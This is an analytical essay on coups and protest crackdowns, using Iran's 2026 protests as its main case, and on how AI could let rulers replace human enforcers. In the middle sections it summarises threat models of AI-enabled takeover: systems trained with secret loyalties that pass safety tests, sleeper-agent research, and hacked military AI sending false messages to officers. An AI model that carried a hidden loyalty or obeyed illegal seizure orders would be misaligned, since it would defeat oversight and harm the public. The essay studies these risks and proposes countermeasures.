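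In Iran Human Rights' *Eyewitness Accounts*, a witness from the northern city of Behshahr said that people entered the central square at noon and that the police at first used only tear gas. The internet went down by about 7 p.m., the witness said, and then members of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a military force separate from the regular army, and of its militia, the Basij, fired on the crowd with rifles and machine guns. Amnesty International verified videos of security forces shooting from streets and rooftops, often at people's heads and torsos, and concluded that most of the massacres took place on 8 and 9 January.

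The crackdown had made protests much smaller by 11 January, and observers recorded only one between 14 and 28 January. Students led another wave in late February.

Nobody has established how many people died. The figures in the table come from the UK bulletin, Iran Human Rights' *At Least 3,428 Protesters Killed in Iran; Serious Risk of Protester Executions*, and the Wikipedia article *2025–2026 Iranian protests*, which collects official and press figures. HRANA is a news agency run by human rights activists in the United States.

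| Who gave the figure | When | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian government | January | 3,117 |
| Iran Human Rights | Mid-January | At least 3,428 protesters, in 15 provinces |
| HRANA | 5 February | 7,015 confirmed and 11,744 under review |
| Estimates cited by the UK government | Mid-January | About 12,000 to 20,000 |
| Local health officials, cited in the press | Late January | 30,000 to 36,500 |

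The low figures from human rights groups are minimums, because these groups count only deaths they have verified. If HRANA confirmed every case under review, its total would be 18,759, far above the government's figure but well below the highest estimates. Officials said most of the dead were security personnel or bystanders attacked by "rioters", according to BBC's *We all know someone who was killed*. A UN fact-finding mission rejected that account in September 2026. It concluded that security forces killed people on a massive scale in every province, including at least 221 children, and that many of the violations were crimes against humanity, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026).

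### Why Iran's forces held

The order in which the regime used its forces probably mattered most. According to Middle East Eye's *Iran protests*, police went out first, followed by riot police and some Basij, and in Tehran special units of the IRGC did most of the live firing. The regime could therefore keep reluctant police away from the worst of the killing. This fits the study summarized by Peace Science Digest, which found that defection is less likely the more a country divides security work among separate forces.

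Suppose a regime has 20,000 enforcers (soldiers and police who can suppress a crowd) and needs 5,000 of them to survive. Its opponents have to persuade more than 15,000, or 75 per cent, to refuse orders. If 5,000 belong to a special force chosen for its loyalty, the regime can survive even if all the others refuse.

Iran's regular army might have changed the outcome, but its soldiers had good reason to wait. According to an analysis by Iran International, the army would have turned only if it believed it could defeat the IRGC and the Basij and would survive the fall of the Islamic Republic. Even a soldier who hated the regime could have concluded that refusing orders would lead to civil war.

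In the Kurdish city of Sanandaj, witnesses reported militia fighters from Iraq, who were unlikely to have relatives in the crowd. The Center for Human Rights in Iran's *Unreported Atrocities* (2026) also reports that forces in provincial cities had explicit orders to shoot indiscriminately. A doctor in Isfahan told EA WorldView that he believed commanders had promised there would be no investigations, though he inferred this from what he saw and had not heard the order. Such a promise would have removed one of the main reasons for a soldier to refuse.

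Nobody has surveyed the men who fired, so it is unclear how much each explanation matters. But faster organizing probably would not have changed the result, since the protests had already spread to every province in under two weeks. After the shooting began, a tool that brought out more people would have helped only if some of the forces with machine guns had then stopped firing.

*The Disruptive Politics of AI* (Feldstein and Joshi, 2026) cites Nepal and Bangladesh, where young protesters with smartphones forced leaders from office. AI does not explain the difference between these countries and Iran. Officers who have just carried out a coup are usually closer to Nepal's position than to Iran's, because they inherit an army others built and have had no time to select a loyal force within it.

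### The argument that loyal machines could replace them

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that loyal AI could replace the soldiers, officials and workers on whom rulers depend. The argument needs four premises:

1. AI can do the work of these people, including the physical work.
2. Armies and governments actually hand the work over.
3. The systems obey one person or a small group, even when the orders are illegal.
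4. Nobody else has systems or weapons able to stop them.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar say that AI in April 2025 was nowhere near capable enough. They thought it plausible that AI would surpass top human experts within five or ten years, including robots that can replace soldiers and manual workers. They cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1, but they acknowledge that robots need significant technical progress to match people at all tasks. Since April 2025, AI has improved enormously at computer work, but much less at physical work such as climbing stairs and handcuffing someone who struggles.

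They expect governments to hand the work over mainly because of competition. An army that fears falling behind a rival may deploy autonomous weapons before it has tested them properly. Some government leaders are already talking about replacing civil servants with AI. Gunitsky notes that Russia's digital development minister said AI could replace half of the country's officials, and that the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal operations within two years.

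The least obvious premise is that AI systems would obey one person, since armies and regulators would press for systems that follow the law. Forethought replies with a scenario in which a government buys robot soldiers in a hurry and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. The robots then sometimes carry out illegal orders from the head of state. A developer could also build a system with a secret loyalty, which passes its safety tests but later acts for one person. Researchers have already built small "sleeper agents", models whose goals stay hidden until a trigger appears, so the danger is not purely speculative. It is still unclear whether anyone could hide such a loyalty in a military system that several teams had inspected.

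The plotters would not need to automate the whole army, since a small force can win if the rest do nothing. Replacing strikers is a much larger task. Up to 12 million Germans stopped work in 1920. A regime would probably have machines to replace a few thousand enforcers long before it could automate every power station, port and hospital. A general strike might therefore still be effective after soldiers' refusals no longer were, except among desk workers.

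### From seeing to enforcing

Lian (2026), by contrast, argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that although AI gives autocrats unprecedented powers of surveillance, they still depend on people to carry out coercion, and those people can shirk, defect or disobey. The title compares enforcement to the "last mile" of a delivery, the final trip to the customer's door, which is often the hardest part.

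Lian describes regimes that still rely on people, while Forethought describes a future in which they need not, so the two contradict each other less than they seem to. Their disagreement is about how soon machines can do the work that still requires people. The table gives a judgement of how much of that work machines could do by late 2026.

| Task | What machines can do alone | What people still do |
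|---|---|---|
| Watching and censoring | Search camera footage, read number plates and filter messages | Check doubtful alerts and repair equipment |
| Broadcasting | Present the news with a synthetic face and voice | Decide what to announce and run the transmitters |
| Office work | Sort files, draft orders and answer routine questions | Approve decisions and deal with unusual cases |
| Flying armed drones | Follow a route and, in some models, pursue a chosen target | Transport, arm, launch and repair them, and usually choose targets |
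| Guarding a building | Detect intruders and raise the alarm | Search visitors, clear a crowd and hold the doors |
| Arresting people | Almost nothing | Find, restrain, transport and guard them |
| Supply | Plan routes and order stock | Load vehicles, refuel them and fix breakdowns |

Machines are closest to replacing people in surveillance and killing, and furthest from it in tasks that fall between the two, such as making an arrest or keeping a crowd out of a parliament without a massacre. Rulers who relied on machines too early would therefore have fewer options than rulers with a loyal police force, though that might not matter to a regime prepared to kill as many people as Iran's did.

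Partial automation already reduces the number of people who could refuse. Lawfare argues that AI policing weakens the checks on executive power and concentrates power. Russian state television is a small example. Gunitsky quotes Margarita Simonyan, who heads the network RT, saying that some of its presenters do not exist and "won't get arrested". Such presenters also won't protest on air, as the journalist Marina Ovsyannikova did in 2022 when she walked into a live broadcast with an anti-war sign.

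### How machines change the threshold

Suppose machines reduce the number of enforcers the regime needs in the earlier example from 5,000 to 1,000. More than 19,000 of its 20,000 enforcers must then refuse, which raises the threshold from 75 per cent to 95 per cent. In general, the share that must refuse is more than 1 − *N*/*T*, where *N* is the number of enforcers the regime needs and *T* is the number it has.

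The higher threshold also makes each refusal less likely. Suppose all soldiers want to be on the winning side and expect 80 per cent of the others to refuse. If the threshold is 75 per cent, they expect the regime to fall, so they can safely refuse. If it is 95 per cent, they expect the regime to survive and punish anyone who refused, so they obey, and a mutiny that would have succeeded never begins.

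But machines make the regime depend on whoever keeps them running. Suppose the drones that replace 4,000 enforcers need at least 300 of their 400 technicians. If 101 technicians stop work, the drones stay on the ground, the regime needs 5,000 enforcers again, and the threshold falls back to 75 per cent. The technicians' refusal would make the soldiers' refusal matter again, though it would not win the struggle. Opponents who focus their appeals on the infantry may be overlooking the people with the most influence.

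### What leverage would remain

A fully automated regime needs no human enforcers, so soldiers could not stop it by refusing orders. Gunitsky and Schneier expect rulers to remain dependent on a small group of engineers, whom they call "digital praetorians" after the Roman emperors' guard. These engineers decide what the ruler sees. They could delay an alert by a few hours or let a recognition system fail, and a ruler without technical knowledge might not notice.

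Russia's treatment of its technology workers suggests that governments understand this. When specialists began to leave after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the state offered them deferments from conscription and subsidized mortgages. But engineers with this much power would not necessarily use it to help the public. The praetorians eventually auctioned the empire, and a modern engineer might make a deal with a rival general. Gunitsky also mentions a prominent AI researcher who thinks such systems will soon run without engineers.

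Limits built in beforehand do not depend on anyone having the courage to refuse orders during a coup. Forethought recommends that government AI follow the law, that armies buy their systems from several independent suppliers, and that no single person command enough military AI to stage a coup. Suppose four suppliers each provide machines that replace 1,000 enforcers. If two suppliers' machines refuse illegal orders, the regime needs 3,000 people instead of 1,000, and the threshold for refusals falls from 95 to 85 per cent. Forethought acknowledges that a leader who expects to seize power has good reason to remove such limits first, but argues that some, such as contract terms enforced by the software itself, are hard for one person to remove.

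Foreign governments and companies may also have some control over a ruler's AI, because most autocracies cannot build the strongest AI and have to rent it. OpenAI and Oracle, for example, will operate the Emirates' new data centre, and in June 2026 Washington showed that it could force a provider to withdraw its models. A ruler who has downloaded an open-weight model and owns the machines to run it is much less exposed to this control.

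Pressure from abroad can save lives without removing those in power. The UK bulletin cites reports that Iran halted the executions of more than 800 protesters after the United States threatened to intervene. By September, according to the UN mission, Iran had still executed at least 29 men in connection with the protests. Outsiders would have even less to withhold from a country that builds the strongest AI itself.

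## Comparing the two sides' speed gains

How much AI speeds up a whole effort depends on how much faster it makes the tasks it can help with, and on how much of the total time those tasks used to take. If people do the tasks one after another, the total speed gain is

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*)

Here *p* is the share of time spent, without AI, on tasks that AI would speed up, and *s* is the speed gain on those tasks. (The *p* in the example about army officers is a probability.) Engineers call the formula Amdahl's law and use it to estimate how much faster a program runs with extra processors.

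Suppose AI makes suitable tasks ten times as fast for both sides. The opponents spend 40 per cent of their time on such tasks and the rest travelling, waiting and deciding whether to take the risk, so they become about 1.6 times as fast overall (1/(0.6 + 0.04)). The consolidators spend 70 per cent of their time on suitable tasks, so they become about 2.7 times as fast (1/(0.3 + 0.07)). If the consolidators need 48 hours without AI and the opponents 72, as in the earlier examples, then with AI the consolidators finish in about 18 hours and the opponents in about 46.

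These inputs are invented, and swapping the two shares reverses the result, with the opponents finishing in about 27 hours and the consolidators in about 31. A better model would make much less difference. Even if it made suitable tasks 1,000 times as fast instead of ten times, opponents who spend 40 per cent of their time on them would be only 1.7 times as fast overall.

AI can also make a task slower. For example, convincing fakes make the news harder to check. Suppose the opponents spend a tenth of their time checking news, and fakes triple the time this takes. If they spend another 40 per cent of their time on tasks that become ten times as fast, and the remaining half does not change, their total speed gain is 1/(0.5 + 0.04 + 0.3), or about 1.2.

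No published study appears to have measured both sides' gains, or even the share of time that either side spends on tasks suited to AI. Research on face recognition in China measured only the police's gains, and Chenoweth and colleagues' evaluation, planned for late 2026, covers only tools for movements. For now, the most useful approach is to ask which step delays each side and whether AI can shorten it.

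### Tasks done at the same time

The formula assumes that each task waits for the one before, but opponents usually do several things at once. Suppose supporters need five hours to travel to the capital, and volunteers spend four of those hours translating appeals. If AI makes the translation ten times as fast, the formula gives a gain of 1.67, because the total work falls from 9 hours to 5.4. But AI saves no time, because the journey still takes five hours.

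In such cases the total time depends on the critical path, the longest chain of tasks that must be done in order. To find it, organizers can list the tasks, note which ones must wait for which, and add up the times along each chain. Shortening a task on the longest chain helps only until another chain becomes the longest. If the translations took eight hours instead of four, AI would cut the total from eight hours to five, and travel would then be the limit.

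### A sudden coup with human troops and a working network

Plotters have usually done most of their planning before the first move, so although AI may have improved the plan, that saves no time in the consolidation period. Their slowest step is convincing other commanders that the coup has succeeded, and a commander who is waiting to see what the other brigades do will not decide faster because the announcement is well written.

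The opponents' slowest step is getting enough people to the right place. In Seoul, alerting the party took only about a tenth of the time before the vote. So neither side gains much from AI, though the opponents probably gain slightly more, because they start unprepared and have more drafting, translating and sorting left to do. The opponents would save more time if lawmakers agreed in advance to set off for parliament without waiting for a call.

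Forethought describes a scenario in which AI could shorten the plotters' slowest step. Most of an army relies on the same AI system for strategic advice, and a few senior officers hack it and use it to send everyone the false message that the coup has broad support and is already over. Officers who would normally wait for news from one another would instead all get this message within minutes. An army can make this harder by using several independent AI systems and keeping a way for commanders to talk directly.

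### The same coup during a blackout

Without a network, delivering messages becomes the opponents' slowest step. In the first example, they spent 28.8 of their 72 hours on tasks that AI can speed up. Suppose that carrying messages by hand adds 24 hours, and that a model on a laptop makes those tasks only three times as fast. The opponents then need 43.2 + 24 + 9.6 = 76.8 hours, which is more than the 72 they needed with a network and no AI. If everyone already knows where to meet when the phones go down, and this cuts the extra 24 hours to four, the total falls to 56.8 hours.

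The consolidators still have to convince other commanders, which is easier when those commanders can't see crowds on their phones. But if the blackout also cuts off the consolidators' own AI, they need 48 hours again instead of 18, so exempting their AI services saves them 30 hours in this example.

Regimes can also choose when to end a blackout. Chenoweth describes how Myanmar's regime restored access after doing something horrific to an activist, so that the news would spread and terrify people, then cut access again before they could organize a response.

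### A gradual takeover by an elected leader

A leader who spends several years dismantling the checks on their power can use AI for much more of the work, because most of it is office work. Forethought points out that governments often have legal powers they don't fully use because they lack staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could enforce neglected laws only against political opponents. The leader could also replace officials in bodies meant to limit the government, such as an electoral commission, with AI systems that never refuse an instruction. The slowest steps are then the ones with fixed dates, such as elections and the ends of judges' terms.

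Such a leader also has time to buy surveillance equipment. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, an article for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), that governments that could never have built China's surveillance system can now buy important parts of it ready-made. They conclude that AI on balance helps the rulers in countries that are becoming more autocratic.

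Opponents have more time too, and AI can do some of the work that used to need a large organization. In 2018, Russian activists used AI to search huge amounts of polling station video for people stuffing ballot boxes. Chenoweth reports that the government then stopped publicly releasing the election footage that this method depended on.

The opponents' slowest step is agreeing that the leader has gone too far. Each measure may look minor or arguably legal, and people who disagree about whether a seizure is under way will not act together. Parties, unions and lawyers' associations can prepare by publishing a list of acts, such as postponing an election or ignoring the highest court, to which they will all respond. This gives a gradual takeover a recognizable starting date. AI can watch official publications for such acts, but the groups have to negotiate the list themselves.

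### A seizure backed by automated force

If machines that obey the consolidators replace most soldiers, the consolidators' slowest step comes before the seizure begins. They have to get the machines bought, deployed and under their control, which may take years. After that, they have few commanders left to convince, and the seizure itself could take hours. Opponents who start organizing only when the seizure begins may have missed their best chance, which was during those years of preparation.

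Plotters could prepare faster by taking over machines that someone else had bought. Forethought warns that if one developer's AI designs most of an army's systems, those systems may share security flaws, so one successful attack could work on many of them. It also describes how plotters could build a new force faster, by using AI and robots to design and manufacture weapons without employing anyone who might report it. Raising a private army has always been slow and visible because it takes so many people.

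Buying machines from several suppliers divides up force, but according to *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a paper on how civilian governments could lose control, this helps only if no single coalition can block every way of recovering control. Suppose four suppliers' machines would all refuse illegal orders, but all depend on the same cloud company. If the head of that company joins the plotters, they can disable all the machines at once, and having four suppliers protects the country no better than having one. Parliaments therefore need to check what the suppliers have in common at the time the government buys the machines.

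### When a few people have much stronger AI

The calculations so far assume that both sides have AI of similar strength. Forethought argues that a few people could gain far stronger AI than everyone else. The number of leading developers may shrink as training costs rise, and a government might merge the remaining projects for security reasons. A developer that automates its own research could also pull far ahead of its rivals. Within that developer, AI might replace most of the researchers who now use the newest models, while the chief executive or the head of state could demand a version without safeguards or monitoring. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a similar danger, in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted use of their company's unreleased system.

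A small lead could also grow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that when growth keeps accelerating, whoever is slightly ahead gets proportionally further ahead, even if everyone follows the same path. If a technology's capability doubles every year, a developer with a six-month lead has technology about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. Once capability doubles every three months, the same lead means a fourfold advantage.

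Stronger AI alone would change the race less than this suggests. Consolidators who spend 70 per cent of their time on suitable tasks become 2.7 times as fast when *s* is 10, and can never become more than 3.3 times as fast, however strong their AI is. They can gain much more if AI also takes over work that people used to do. If that raises suitable tasks to 95 per cent of their time, they become 6.9 times as fast when *s* is 10 and almost 20 times as fast when *s* is 1,000. The formula leaves out anything they could not do at all without AI, such as breaking into an army's communications.

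In spring 2026 Anthropic decided that a new model, Claude Mythos, was too dangerous to release to the public because it could find and exploit security flaws on its own. It gave access to its staff, a few customers and, later, the partners in Project Glasswing, a programme to strengthen cyber defences. The partners included Apple, Google and JP Morgan Chase.

A company can therefore have a model well ahead of anything the public can use, and choose by its own criteria who gets it. Opposition parties and unions were not obvious candidates for such a programme. But several large organizations had access and the model's existence was public, so this was far from the secret advantage that Forethought fears. By June the public could use Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model with safeguards, though the US government's order soon took it offline for almost three weeks.

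People less worried about exclusive access expect capability to spread, because rivals catch up, prices fall and open-weight models follow some months later. If the price of a task falls tenfold each year, a job that costs $10,000 today will cost $10 in three years. Jennifer Pan, in the interview with Truex, adds that people can retrain open-weight models to remove some of the political limits their developers built in.

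Anastasopoulos and Lian are less reassured. They note that many open models come from companies in authoritarian countries, and that outsiders can't easily check how those companies trained them. The leading American companies mostly keep their best models closed, so activists who use those models have to send the companies their data and accept sudden changes in price or access.

Lower prices also help rulers, because a ministry can run thousands of copies of a model while an opposition party runs one. The extra copies don't help with translating an appeal, but they help greatly with searching for security flaws or reading a whole city's messages. For tasks like these last two, a lag of several months also matters, because a coup will be over long before the opponents catch up.

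### What researchers expect

Davidson and his colleagues at Forethought are the most worried about the consolidators' advantage, but they do not think it is inevitable. They believe countermeasures could reduce the risk to very low levels if work on them starts now.

Chenoweth thinks that autocratic governments are already ahead because they have monopolized the advantages of new technologies, and that resistance movements may be falling further behind by adopting AI slowly. If so, opponents can do more to improve their position than if the problem were a monopoly on advanced AI, because they can learn to use existing tools but mostly can't prevent such a monopoly.

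Pan does not think a new technology is bound to favour either governments or citizens. She told Truex that people expected social media to bring democracy, and that it helped them coordinate but did not have the political results they hoped for. She also points out that China had mass surveillance before language models existed, so AI may add less to a government's power than people assume. She thinks much depends on who controls the models.

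Carrozza and colleagues think the effect depends on a country's institutions and civil society. China is their main example of the limits of control, because recorded incidents of public dissent have kept rising there as surveillance has grown. They acknowledge that surveillance may have prevented other protests. The number of incidents therefore can't show how many there would have been without surveillance.

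Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the state often has the advantage at first, because advanced surveillance requires money and central coordination, but that citizens later learn how the systems work and find ways around them. That is encouraging for people living under a long dictatorship, but a coup may be over before its opponents have learned much.

These researchers consider different rulers and different kinds of AI. Forethought focuses on future systems that surpass human experts, while the others mostly discuss governments using today's technology over months or years. None of them estimates how much time AI would save either side in the 48 hours after a coup.

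### Why fewer mass movements succeed

Mass movements have been losing more often, which could be read as a sign that technology already favours rulers. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, reports that the success rate of nonviolent campaigns to remove a government or win independence reached 65 per cent in the 1990s and has been below 34 per cent since 2010. The Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab*, which Chenoweth directs, reports that about 90 per cent of mass movements demanding democracy have been defeated since 2010, but does not explain how it counted. Failures after 2019 are unlikely to account for the whole difference, so the two figures probably cover different sets of campaigns.

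*How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* (Crabtree and Holbein, 2026) gives another reason for caution. It re-examines the evidence behind *Why Civil Resistance Works* and concludes that it does not clearly show a large advantage for nonviolent campaigns over armed ones. This result concerns the comparison between the two methods, not the decline, but the estimates the paper describes as unstable come from the same field of research. Most decades have only a few dozen campaigns, so a handful of outcomes can noticeably shift the success rate.

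If the decline is real, technology is at most part of the explanation. Armed campaigns have been succeeding less often since the 1970s, long before smartphones, and only 8 per cent have succeeded since 2010. In the 2020 article, Chenoweth mainly blames changes in the movements. At its peak, the average nonviolent campaign involved 2.7 per cent of a country's population in the 1990s but only 1.3 per cent after 2010. More than half of the nonviolent campaigns of the 2010s had a violent fringe, compared with about a third in earlier decades. Many of the 2010s campaigns also relied on demonstrations instead of strikes.

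Technology may have contributed to some of these changes by making protest easier to start. Social media can bring out a large crowd before anyone has built an organization that can negotiate, plan a strike or keep people involved. If so, social media sped up mobilization but also left movements weaker, and AI could have the same effect. But language models can't have caused the fall that Chenoweth measured, because the figures end in 2019 and ChatGPT came out in 2022.

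Rulers have also learned from earlier defeats, often without new technology. In the 2025 talk, Chenoweth said security forces now warn recruits that protesters will put carnations in their gun barrels and that the protesters work for foreign enemies. Governments also pay off their inner circles and, as Iran's does, divide their security forces.
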